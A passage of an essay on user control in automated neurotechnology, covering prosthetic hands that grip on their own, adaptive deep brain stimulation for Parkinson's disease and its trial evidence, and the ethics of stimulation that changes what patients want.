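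Shared control also lets users relax while holding something. Participants in the Utah experiment used about half as much muscle activity because they could rely on the machine to maintain the grip. Once people learn to do this, relaxing is no longer a clear sign that they want to put the object down. Designers could address this by disabling the slip reflex whenever the muscle signal points towards opening, even weakly. The hand would then drop objects slightly more often, but it would not tighten when the user was trying to let go.

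A hand that prevents slips can also frustrate the user, though less seriously, by gripping too hard. The EPFL software had one fixed target force for every object. *Haptic Shared Control Improves Neural Efficiency During Myoelectric Prosthesis Use* (2022) describes software that takes the target force from the user. The user first lifts the object for at least a second without breaking or dropping it, and the software stores the average grip force. A blue light shows that automatic control is available, and when the user next triggers a grasp, the hand closes to the stored force. The strength of the grip then reflects the user's intent, although a force that suits a full bottle could crush an empty one.

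### What users say about automatic grasping

Much of the evidence on users' views is indirect, because it comes from research on trust and touch. In *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback*, people repeatedly said they could not trust a prosthesis to do what they expected. The most common error, which 37.5% of survey participants reported, was failing to hold objects without dropping or crushing them. Some worried about holding a baby or shaking hands. Participants often valued reliability above extra functions.

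These complaints support automatic grasping only if it is predictable. A hand that held a cup more securely would solve the most common problem, but one that sometimes closed unexpectedly could make the distrust worse, especially around a baby.

*Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* reports interviews in which all the participants said that interference with electrodes on the skin made them feel that something else was controlling the prosthesis. After switching to implanted electrodes, one man trusted the hand to carry a glass of wine. He also became less tolerant of errors, and when the hand opened or closed unintentionally, he took it to the engineers as a malfunction instead of accepting it as he would have before. The clearer signal gave him security without automating any of the grasp.

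George gives another reason people reject capable hands. He told NPR that engineers can build a robotic hand that performs tasks better than its user, "but when you actually give that to someone, they don't like it", because it feels foreign and out of their control. This is a researcher's account of users' reactions, but it explains why the Utah team left grip strength to the user.

Other engineers are automating more of the grasp. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) describes hands that determine what to grasp, how and when, while the user mainly moves the hand into position. The argument for this design is that triggering or confirming every grasp becomes physically and psychologically tiring over a day. But if putting the hand near an object counts as a request to grasp it, the user has to keep the hand away from anything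 they don't want to pick up.

Of the participants who tried an autonomous prosthesis in *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026), 70% agreed in a questionnaire that it was easy to guide, and 85% disagreed that the control method was frustrating. Fewer (60%) reported that the wrist generally moved as expected. But although most found the prosthesis easy to guide, 65% disagreed that it felt like their own hand.

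Convenience may even outweigh accuracy. In the tests of gesture control, people rated the autonomous mode fairly highly although it was less accurate. A hybrid mode was about as accurate as manual control and about as popular as the autonomous mode. Novelty may have raised the ratings for automation, since first-time users had no long-term experience of its mistakes.

People who use assistive robot arms have said more directly how much control they want. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm movement rated how much automation they wanted, from 0 for none to 10 for a fully autonomous robot. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because participants wanted to stay independent of technical devices. Participants in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* liked automatic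 movement as a backup when they got stuck or felt unwell, but did not want it on all the time.

Amputees may feel differently about a prosthetic hand than wheelchair users do about a robot arm mounted beside them, because the prosthesis replaces their own hand. Some may prefer a hand that takes more effort to control over a more automatic one. According to *Redefining Prosthetic Needs*, a review of research on upper-limb loss, participants were willing to learn more complex controls if the prosthesis could do more.

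## Brain stimulation that adjusts itself to symptoms

Unlike a prosthetic hand, adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease needs no command from its user. An implant records a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse, and changes its current to match.

Parkinson's disease causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. The main drug, levodopa, wears off between doses, so many patients alternate between "on" time, when their symptoms are under control, and "off" time, when they return. Too much treatment can cause dyskinesia, or involuntary movement. Conventional DBS delivers the same current all day. Adaptive DBS is meant to deliver more as the drug wears off and less while it is working.

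### How a brain rhythm sets the current

The electrodes sit in one of two areas deep in the brain that help control movement. They deliver the current and record the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians look for a peak in this activity between 8 and 30 cycles per second, usually in the beta band (about 13 to 30). The implant then tracks the strength of the activity in a narrow band around the peak. Beta activity is usually strong when a patient is off medication and weaker once the drug takes effect.

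Clinicians can choose between two modes. The slower one, called dual threshold, compares the strength of the rhythm, *P*, with a lower threshold *P*₁ and an upper threshold *P*₂:

- If *P* is above *P*₂, the current rises gradually, up to a maximum *I*ₘₐₓ.
- If *P* is between *P*₁ and *P*₂, the current stays the same.
- If *P* is below *P*₁, the current falls gradually, down to a minimum *I*ₘᵢₙ.

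By default, increases in current take about two and a half minutes and decreases about five, which is slow enough to follow the effects of medication. In the faster mode, the current goes to its maximum when the rhythm is above a single threshold and to its minimum when the rhythm is below it. Each change takes about a quarter of a second. This mode is meant to cut short long bursts of beta activity, which researchers associate with symptoms. A newer method responds to the length of these bursts. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026), it was about as helpful as constant stimulation for people whose feet "freeze" while walking.

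The clinician sets a maximum and a minimum current. The maximum is the highest safe current that controls symptoms with few side effects while the patient is off medication. The minimum is the lowest current that still controls symptoms while the medication is working. To find the thresholds for the slower mode, the clinician holds the current at each limit and averages the rhythm over 30 seconds. Earlier studies let the current fall to zero, but in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

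These limits keep the software within a narrow range. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) reports that in the main trial, the limits in the slower mode averaged 2.1 and 3.0 milliamps, although the hardware allows settings up to 25.5.

Within that range, the device responds to the beta rhythm, a marker of symptoms, and not to what the patient wants. A higher current can loosen a stiff hand but also impair speech. A patient about to make a phone call might accept a stiffer hand for clearer speech, but the beta rhythm contains no information about that preference. Patients can change the rhythm by moving, and clinicians have them flex their wrists to check that the current responds, but the software does not treat the movement as a command.

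The device can also misread the marker. Heartbeats and movement can contaminate the recording. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (2025), a study of eight patients, clinicians had to solve this problem, among others, because it caused wrong adjustments. If a patient has two implants, one could detect the other's current and respond to it. The FDA says the labelling therefore tells clinicians not to use the adaptive mode in anyone with more than one implant.

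### What the patient's controller can change

Patients have a handheld controller with an app. It gives them some choices, but the clinician decides what most of those choices do.

| Setting | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which rhythm the implant tracks, and the thresholds | Clinician |
| The highest and lowest current | Clinician |
| The current between those limits | Software |
| Adaptive or constant stimulation | Patient, who can pause the adaptive mode |
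| The constant current that follows a pause | Clinician |
| Stimulation on or off | Patient |

Pausing the adaptive mode stops the automatic changes but does not turn off the stimulation. The implant returns to a constant current that the clinician has programmed, which may be higher than the current at the moment of the pause. If the software has lowered the current to 2.1 milliamps and the constant setting is 2.6, a patient who pauses because of a side effect would get more current and might also need to turn it down or off.

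Constant stimulation is still a sensible safe state for most people with Parkinson's disease. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) explain in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* that patients with conventional DBS can switch it off in an emergency or for a medical procedure, but that expert guidelines favour leaving it on because the symptoms are constant. Switching off can also be frightening. *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women* (2025) reports interviews with 12 women who had DBS, and anxiety about the device turning off was one of the five main themes.

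The FDA says the system should not be implanted in patients who cannot operate its controller and have no one to help them. But patients may most want to pause the adaptive mode when their hands are shaking or stiff, which is also when they are most likely to need that help.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence on adaptive DBS comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on its main group of 68 people, who were already stable on constant stimulation. Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive settings. People who found both adaptive modes acceptable then used each for about 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which, while those who found only one acceptable used that one.

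The participants kept symptom diaries. A participant counted as a success if their daily "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia was no more than two hours shorter than with constant stimulation.

| Result | Slower mode (dual threshold) | Faster mode (single threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| People evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Met the goal | 91% | 79% |
| Average change in good "on" time | 1.3 hours more per day | 0.6 hours more per day |
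| Average change in "off" time | 1.6 hours less per day | 0.7 hours less per day |
| Preferred adaptive stimulation | 28 of 40 | 22 of 33 |
| Preferred constant stimulation | 4 of 40 | 7 of 33 |
| No preference | 8 of 40 | 4 of 33 |

The goal was easy to meet, since a participant could lose almost two hours of good time a day and still count as a success. The two-hour margin was set late, after the FDA found a statistical flaw in the original definition. The average gains in the slower mode are more impressive, but participants knew when they were receiving adaptive stimulation and always tried it after constant stimulation, so expectation or the passage of time could explain some of the improvement. Clinicians' ratings of movement were slightly worse in the slower mode, by 2.6 points on average, and quality of life barely changed. The FDA concluded that the trial could not show whether adaptive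 stimulation works better than constant stimulation.

The preference figures leave out people who had already rejected a mode. Clinicians set up the slower mode in 46 people, but six found it unacceptable during the adjustment period. Counting them, 61% of those who tried the slower mode preferred it to constant stimulation, and the equivalent figure for the faster mode is 51%. Others never got to try a mode, some because their recordings had no usable signal. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, notes that about a third of the original 68 were missing from the analysis, and that there is still no reliable way to predict who will benefit.

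*BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview by Medtronic, which makes the implant, gives a much higher figure of 98% who preferred adaptive stimulation. These were the 44 of 45 participants who chose to continue with it after the evaluation. Returning to constant stimulation meant leaving the study, so the survey is a better measure of preference. The common reasons Medtronic lists for preferring adaptive stimulation are all about symptoms and side effects. They show that many people liked the results, but they don't show how people felt about the device making changes on its own.

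Side effects were common while clinicians were finding the right settings. Across the main group and a smaller second group, 39 of 70 people (56%) had a problem related to stimulation during the adjustment period, most often dyskinesia or worse Parkinson's symptoms. During the evaluation, 17 of 60 (28%) did. Most of these problems went away after reprogramming, a change of mode or a pause. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues report no serious device-related events through the long-term follow-up, which lasted about ten months. In an optional extension after that, one person had two such events, a fall and a spinal fracture.

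The trial also provides some evidence that pausing is useful. Investigators told participants to pause the adaptive mode whenever they felt it wasn't working well, and then contact the clinic. During the adjustment period, 25 people had the adaptive mode paused or suspended because of a problem. But the FDA's figures do not separate pauses by patients from pauses by clinicians, so they do not show how often patients recognized a problem and paused the mode themselves.

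The study of eight patients had similarly mixed results. Overall well-being improved for the group, but only three patients improved significantly in individual analyses. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. As in ADAPT-PD, the patients knew which kind of stimulation they were receiving.

### Approval in Europe and the United States

Adaptive DBS is now an approved treatment. Japan has allowed it since 2020. Medtronic (2025) announced in January 2025 that its system had received the CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union, and approval in the United Kingdom. The FDA approved it on February 20, 2025, for carefully selected patients. As of May 2026, Medtronic listed Parkinson's disease as the only condition for which the adaptive mode was approved.

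Medtronic had already built the adaptive function into its Percept implants but left it disabled. Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease* reported that more than 40,000 people had one of these implants by the time of the US approval. A clinician can turn on the function through software, without another operation.

This spares patients surgery, but someone who agreed to an implant with a constant current may later have a current that changes by itself. Their consent to the operation does not settle whether they want this. The FDA expects clinicians to explain the risks and arrange regular follow-up, particularly in the first two months. It also wants patients to be able to get extra appointments promptly, because side effects were common during adjustment.

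### Stimulation that the user triggers

Essential tremor is better suited to stimulation on demand. It mainly causes shaking when people use their hands, so they may need the current only for tasks such as drinking or writing. Merner and colleagues mention that these patients may already turn off their stimulators to save the battery. *Controlling our brains* (Brown and colleagues, 2016) discusses a person with essential tremor who could trigger their DBS at will through a brain-computer interface, whereas the Parkinson's system starts stimulation in response to a symptom marker.

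This arguably adds freedom, because only the user knows when a tremor matters. Someone might not mind their hand shaking while watching television but want it steady to eat a bowl of soup. They could also avoid the current and its side effects the rest of the time. A button would offer the same choice, but the hand needed to press it may be shaking or already holding the spoon.

Using a brain trigger takes attention. Before each drink, the user has to remember to start the current, produce the right brain signal and check that it worked, and they may have to stop the current afterwards. A reaction test like the one used with the Utah hand could measure how much attention this takes and whether practice reduces it.

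Designers could reduce the effort by triggering stimulation with the brain activity that normally accompanies reaching. The user would then get stimulation just by picking up a cup. But the current would also start when they reached for something and didn't want stimulation, so the trigger would be less of a command. Having to imagine a particular movement takes more effort but gives the user more control over when the current starts.

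A false trigger is usually less serious here than in a muscle stimulator, because the current is meant to steady a movement the user is already making. It could still cause tingling or slurred speech. Missed triggers may be more frustrating, since the user's hand would keep shaking and they would have to try again.

Controlling stimulation by thought would be a much greater burden in Parkinson's disease, where symptoms can last all day and a person might spend much of that time triggering relief. Automatic adjustment with a simple override seems better for these patients. For someone with essential tremor, the implant could similarly stimulate by default during hand movements, with a button to cancel it. But a single case cannot show which arrangement most users would prefer.

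### How much control patients want

Researchers who work on adaptive DBS disagree about how much control patients should have. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 people involved in such trials, which covered movement disorders and psychiatric conditions. Thirteen (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation.

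That figure counts the people who brought up the subject, not all of whom wanted to give patients more control. Some stressed that patients need to be able to reject unwanted stimulation. Others worried about misuse when the current affects the brain's reward system, and thought people with essential tremor could safely have more discretion. One thought the option to switch to conventional stimulation already removes much of the concern. Another wanted clinicians to need the patient's permission each time they changed the settings.

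Merner and colleagues recruited 52 people with Parkinson's disease and interviewed them before DBS surgery and three and six months after it. At each interview, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulation settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives. All were to receive conventional DBS, which they could turn on and off but not program.

The researchers expected patients to want more control over the stimulator after surgery, but they wanted less. Over the same period, their sense of control over their lives increased. The interviews of 39 patients who completed all three showed a similar change:

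| What patients said they wanted | Before surgery | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control of the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because people often gave reasons for more than one arrangement. One patient who wanted control said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Others trusted the clinical team more than themselves, or worried that they might damage the stimulator or hurt themselves.

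Patients whose sense of control over their lives rose more tended to want less control over the device, but the correlation was modest (*r* = −0.31). This suggests that one change accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show that giving up control of the settings made anyone feel more in control of their life. Patients may have stopped wanting to adjust the device because it was working.

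Several patients also changed their minds about whether an on/off switch counts as control. Before surgery they thought it gave them none, but by the end of the study they thought it gave them primary control. A lower rating for desired control may therefore reflect this change as well as greater trust in the clinic.

Smaller studies of people with other conditions had similar results. Merner and colleagues describe a 2016 study, by Klein's group, of people who had DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most were uncomfortable with having sole or primary control of the settings and preferred to leave them to the clinical team. This preference for trusted people may not extend to software that changes the settings between appointments.

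More recent interviews add detail about living with a stimulator but do not answer that question. The Korean women also spoke about the treatment becoming less effective and the cost of replacing batteries. *Beyond Innovation* (2026) examines the burdens of maintaining DBS, using interviews from 2016 to 2018 with 19 patients in Greece, as well as caregivers, activists and health professionals. Neither work is about adaptive stimulation, but they suggest that dependence on clinics, batteries and repairs limits patients' control in ways a better algorithm would not fix.

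### Fewer symptoms, but less idea of what the device is doing

Supporters of automatic adjustment can argue that Parkinson's disease threatens a patient's control more than the device does. A person whose legs freeze in a doorway cannot do what they intend, however many settings they can change. If adaptive stimulation gives them an extra hour of good movement a day, they can spend that hour cooking, working or seeing friends. Merner and colleagues' results support this view, because the patients in their study felt more in control of their lives even though they had little control over the stimulator.

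But those patients received a constant current. They knew when a clinician changed it and could watch for the effects. With adaptive stimulation, a person who feels slow in the afternoon may not know whether the drug has worn off, the current has fallen or they are just tired. Each explanation calls for a different response, such as taking the next dose, pausing the adaptive mode or resting. A patient who does not suspect the device is unlikely to press the pause button, and several of the researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed worried that patients would not notice wrong adjustments.

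Stanslaski and colleagues explain that in earlier work, whether patients noticed adaptive stimulation depended on how fast the current changed, because a rapid change can cause tingling. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians adjusted the faster mode to avoid the tingling, which made the treatment more comfortable but also removed a sign that the current had changed.

One researcher suggested that the device could alert patients before turning itself down so that they could override the change, much like the confirmation step in the Chicago muscle stimulator. Alerts might work for occasional large changes in the slower mode. In the faster mode, where the current can change in a quarter of a second, the patient could not answer in time, and frequent alerts would bring back the burden of constant attention.

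A record that patients could check when they felt unwell would be less intrusive. The implant already stores ten-minute averages of the rhythm's strength for up to 60 days, and clinicians can view these alongside changes in the current. Patients can also mark an event, such as a bout of dyskinesia, which makes the implant save a 30-second recording of brain activity. The recording gives the clinic evidence for the next adjustment, but marking an event does not change the current.

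## Brain stimulation that changes what the patient wants

The pause button on a stimulator protects patients only if they can still judge when to use it. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man who had lost that ability. He had started deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier, and it had made him manic, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilizing drug did not help, and his doctors no longer considered him competent to make decisions.

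When doctors adjusted the stimulation, the patient's insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) explains that the range between the two had narrowed as the disease progressed.

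The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose to have it on, and the hospital admitted him to the ward under a legal commitment, in line with his wishes.

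If doctors had asked the patient while he was manic, he might have given the same answer, but it would not have counted as valid consent. Turning the stimulator off did not give him a neutral state in which to decide either, because he was then bedridden. The philosopher Walter Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, sees no clear sign that distress had impaired the patient's judgement, and argues that desperation alone does not make a choice irrational. Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers for his cancer until near the end because he preferred to think clearly. Competent people can rank a clear mind and physical relief differently, so doctors cannot assume that one always comes first.

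But the man also gave up his ability to reconsider when he chose stimulation. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had a duty to offer to switch it off later and ask him again. If he refused that offer while competent, they would have to respect the refusal.

### A request to be "a little happier"

A 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how, after he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

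| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which put both feelings at roughly normal levels. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that constant elation might be unhealthy and that people need room for their mood to rise and fall. The man gave in, but he later stopped coming to his check-ups.

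In a 2012 article on the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors need not raise stimulation above established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks. They pointed out that patients do not choose the settings of a heart pacemaker either. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, replies that everyone is an expert on their own mood, while few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat.

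The man made his request at 3 volts, not during the elation at 4. He may have learned from the test that he could feel better, and wanting to repeat a good experience is not a sign of impaired judgement. But current was stimulating his reward system when he asked, so nobody could tell how much the stimulation, rather than the memory, contributed to his wish.

Other patients have had similar wishes. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people. After clinicians changed their stimulation settings, seven of them had periods of hypomania, a milder form of mania, lasting about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed these periods and wished they had lasted longer, although two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much.

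### When the setting shapes the preference

Suppose *s* is the stimulator's current setting and *p*(*s*) is the setting the patient asks for while at *s*. Following the patient's wishes is straightforward if *p*(*s*) is the same whatever the value of *s*. If it changes with *s*, the patient's latest command is partly a product of the device it is supposed to govern. With only two settings, on and off, there are four possibilities:

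| Request when off | Request when on | What happens if doctors always follow the latest request |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | The stimulator ends up on |
| Off | Off | The stimulator ends up off |
| Off | On | The stimulator stays at whichever setting it started on |
| On | Off | The stimulator keeps switching back and forth |

A patient who always wants to keep their current stimulation setting is the hardest to protect, because they never object to it. Whoever chose the first setting has in effect made the decision for them.

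Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two ways stimulation can affect decisions. It can change whether a patient has the capacity to decide, as it did for the Dutch man. It can also change what a patient chooses while leaving their capacity intact. In one of their invented examples, Ruth has DBS for Parkinson's disease and needs to choose a treatment for bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simpler operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She understands both options equally well either way, so a test of capacity would not reveal the difference.

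Whose intent governs also depends on how the stimulation works. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) separates effects on desire, control and emotion. If stimulation helps someone resist a compulsion they already wanted to resist, their earlier preference still governs. But if it changes the desire itself, the person may approve of the result only because of the treatment.

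### Whose answer should count

Doctors could ask the patient what they want while the stimulator is off, and follow that answer. The stimulation then cannot directly influence the patient's decision about whether to have it. This is often practical because most psychological effects of stimulation fade within a few hours of switching the device off.

Asking the patient with the stimulator off works badly when the illness distorts judgement more than the stimulation does. Another of Meier and D'Sa's invented patients has epilepsy and can weigh complex information only when stimulation is controlling her seizures. In *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, a real patient describes the moment the device came on: "Before there was just fear, now I am back again." Switching it off to ask this patient would mean consulting them when they feel least like themselves.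 It also would not restore the person they were before surgery, since scarring and memories of stimulation remain.

Following the patient's current wish avoids having to decide which state is the real one. It also respects the person who has to live with the treatment. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, warn that if doctors require choices to be "authentic", they may reject unusual ones just because they disapprove.

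Stimulation can make people want more stimulation. Nautilus recounts a 1986 report on an American woman who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation sexually pleasurable and spent whole days pressing the button, with the current almost at full. The stimulation repeatedly disturbed her heart rhythm, and she neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger she used for the controls. Her latest command was always clear, but following it was harming her. Her family eventually pressed her to get help.

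An advance instruction meant to override her own later wishes, known as a Ulysses contract, might have protected her. The name comes from the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. A patient who knows that a high current makes them reckless could set a maximum, list warning signs such as sudden spending, and name someone who may contact the clinic. This lets the patient, rather than the doctor, decide which future requests to distrust.

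An advance instruction is least fair to people who write it before they know what stimulation is like. Someone might forbid any increase in stimulation out of fear of becoming a different person, then find that a modest increase lets them leave the house for the first time in years. Meier and D'Sa explain that the law does not let an earlier decision bind a patient who still has capacity, so giving it priority would require a new legal mechanism. An advance instruction could therefore guide doctors during mania but could not overrule a patient with capacity who asks for more stimulation to feel a little happier.

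The Dutch man's choice resembled an advance instruction, but Glannon points out important differences. Dementia usually removes capacity gradually and permanently, whereas this man lost capacity as soon as the stimulation resumed and could regain it whenever the doctors turned it off. He also chose stimulation so that he could move again, accepting mania as a side effect, and not in order to bind himself.

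The most cautious rule is to count only wishes that the patient holds both with the stimulator on and with it off. If Ruth chose the same operation both times, her doctors would have little reason to think the stimulation had caused her choice. But the rule doesn't settle what to do when the two wishes differ, and some setting has to remain in place in the meantime. The Dutch man could not have met the requirement, because he lacked capacity when stimulated.

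Meier and D'Sa set out five ways to deal with a disagreement. Three pick one of the patient's answers: the one given in the stimulator's usual state, the latest or the earliest. The patient will probably live with the result in the usual state, unless the settings have to change later. A later answer allows more time for reflection, but both the latest and the earliest may depend on how the stimulator was set that day. The other two ways try to reconcile the answers. Doctors can record the patient's reasons word for word in one state and discuss them with the patient in the other. This may expose a passing mood, but the patient still has to judge the reasons in one state or the other, and so never has a neutral view. Doctors can also change the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states. Synofzik's compromise of 3 volts was a similar attempt, but the man wanted more by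 the next day. For the Dutch patient, there was no middle setting.

These rules are more useful in combination. Doctors could promptly follow a competent patient's request for less current, unless a sudden reduction would be dangerous, because lowering the current reduces the device's influence on the patient's next request. They could treat a request for more than the agreed maximum as provisional and ask again a few days later. The hypomanic periods in the OCD interviews lasted about two days, so that delay would outlast many of them. If the patient lost capacity, doctors could follow an advance instruction. Competent patients who need more current would have to wait for it.

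### Treating depression can restore control

Concern about altered preferences can make untreated patients seem freer than they are. Beeker and colleagues argue that DBS is more likely to increase than reduce the autonomy of people with severe depression. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to stay in bed, and second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have particular first-order desires. In Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desire they act on.

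A depressed person may wholeheartedly want to get up, go to work and see friends but be unable to do so. Stimulation that restores their energy and interest helps them do what they already wanted. Such patients can usually also consent to the treatment. Beeker and colleagues cite research in which only 5.4% of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding and 7.6% had impaired reasoning. There are exceptions, such as a woman who, when told that electroconvulsive therapy carried a 1 in 3,000 risk of death, said she hoped to be the one.

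The argument depends on the treatment working. In the main pilot studies, depression scores fell by at least 50% in about half of the patients, but in a later multicentre study only three of 15 people responded within 16 weeks. Beeker and colleagues add that some people who did not count as responders still became more active, made new acquaintances or returned to part-time work.

Frankfurt's test also has a weakness when a device can change preferences, because it checks whether a person's desires fit together but not how they came about. If stimulation made someone want to gamble and also made them approve of being a gambler, they would pass the test. The test supports treating a patient who wanted to get out of bed before the operation and now can, but it is much less helpful for a patient who acquires a new goal and welcomes it.

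### Should ordinary sadness trigger the current?

A closed-loop stimulator for depression would deliver current when it detected a brain signal associated with low mood. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders* (Deli and Green, 2024) describes this use as experimental, whereas regulators have approved closed-loop devices for movement disorders. Deli and Green argue that such devices can strengthen patients' autonomy because the patient's own physiology and behaviour direct the treatment, rather than a doctor's occasional decisions.

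Automatic treatment could be valuable in depression, since a person who cannot get out of bed may also be unable to ask for more current. But a patient can have a low mood without wanting a device to change it. One researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", but said that mood is closer to a person's "core sense of being".

Closed-loop stimulation also makes it harder to compare the patient's wishes in different states. If the device raises the current as soon as mood falls, the patient may never spend long enough in a low mood to decide whether they want stimulation. Asking them only while the device is working well would favour the existing settings. Switching it off to ask again could bring back severe distress or put the patient in danger, so Meier and D'Sa consider their on/off checks less suitable for psychiatric patients.

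An advance instruction suits this device better than a manually controlled one. While well, the patient can help choose how low their mood must fall, and for how long, before the device raises the current. This lets them agree in advance to treatment they may later be too ill to ask for.

Ordinary sadness should not trigger the current by default. Someone at a parent's funeral may want to grieve, and may feel deprived of something if the device lifts their mood during the service. Sadness and the start of a relapse would call for different responses even if they produced a similar signal. The device could wait for a low mood to last for days, or ask the patient before responding to a shorter one. But a person with a history of suicidal depression may become dangerously ill before the device responds. Such a patient might reasonably choose a more sensitive setting and accept that it will sometimes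 dull normal sadness.

Leading researchers disagree about what depression is, and what the device should aim for depends partly on the answer. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who helped develop DBS for depression, told Nautilus that the treatment brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" by removing psychological pain, and that the rest is up to them. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer regards the inability to feel pleasure as the central symptom. A device built on Mayberg's view would stop once the pain had lifted, even if the patient still found life dull. One built on Schlaepfer's might continue until the patient could enjoy things again, which would be closer to the request that Synofzik refused.

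A fast response may also be the wrong goal. Mayberg's first patient felt a sudden lightness in the operating theatre that vanished when the current stopped, but lasting improvement in Mayberg's patients came gradually over months. A device that corrected every dip in mood might produce the brief effect without adding much to the slower recovery. It would also need an upper limit based on something other than a sadness signal, which would be absent in both contentment and hypomania.

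### How often personality changes

Researchers disagree about how common harmful changes are, partly because they count different things. Beeker and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of people with Parkinson's disease develop hypomania after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, the same area targeted in the Dutch man. Rates in small OCD trials are much higher. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, lists one trial in which three of eight people had hypomania and another in which four of eight had temporary hypomanic symptoms. These figures cover different illnesses, brain targets and settings, and a few days of elevated mood during adjustment is not the same as a lasting change of personality.

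Deli and Green cite a critical review which concluded that the ethical literature gives personality change far more attention than its frequency or nature justifies. Dramatic cases are more likely to be published, which supports that criticism. But even if personality changes are rare, they still matter to the patients who have them, and a trial that measures only tremor or mood could miss a change that a spouse would notice. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, still describes the psychiatric effects as poorly understood.

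A change in a patient's behavior after surgery doesn't prove that stimulation caused it, because Parkinson's disease and its drugs can both impair impulse control. Beeker and colleagues describe a 63-year-old man, previously known for his stinginess, who began gambling within a month of starting DBS. He lost his house, his wife wanted a divorce and he attempted suicide three times. The urge to gamble disappeared after his doctors stopped one of his Parkinson's drugs, although the stimulation continued. In another patient, by contrast, aggressive outbursts became stronger or weaker with the current.

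Some changes are harmless, or even the purpose of treatment. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* describes a 59-year-old man with OCD who developed a liking for the singer. *Losing Meaning* points out that a change in personality may be the goal of treating depression. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that divorce or bereavement can also change how people see themselves. They think it matters less whether a patient has changed than whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. That test is reasonable for a new taste in music, but it fails for a patient who enjoys being manic while losing their savings.

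### Consent after the operation

A patient who agrees to surgery cannot know exactly what they will want afterwards. Meier and D'Sa recommend telling patients before implantation that stimulation may influence their later decisions, and reminding them before any further procedure that requires consent. Clinicians should not treat the implant as evidence of incapacity. If a patient seems unable to make a particular decision, Meier and D'Sa want clinicians to change the stimulator's state at least once, in either direction, to see whether capacity returns. A competent patient may refuse this check without losing the right to decide.

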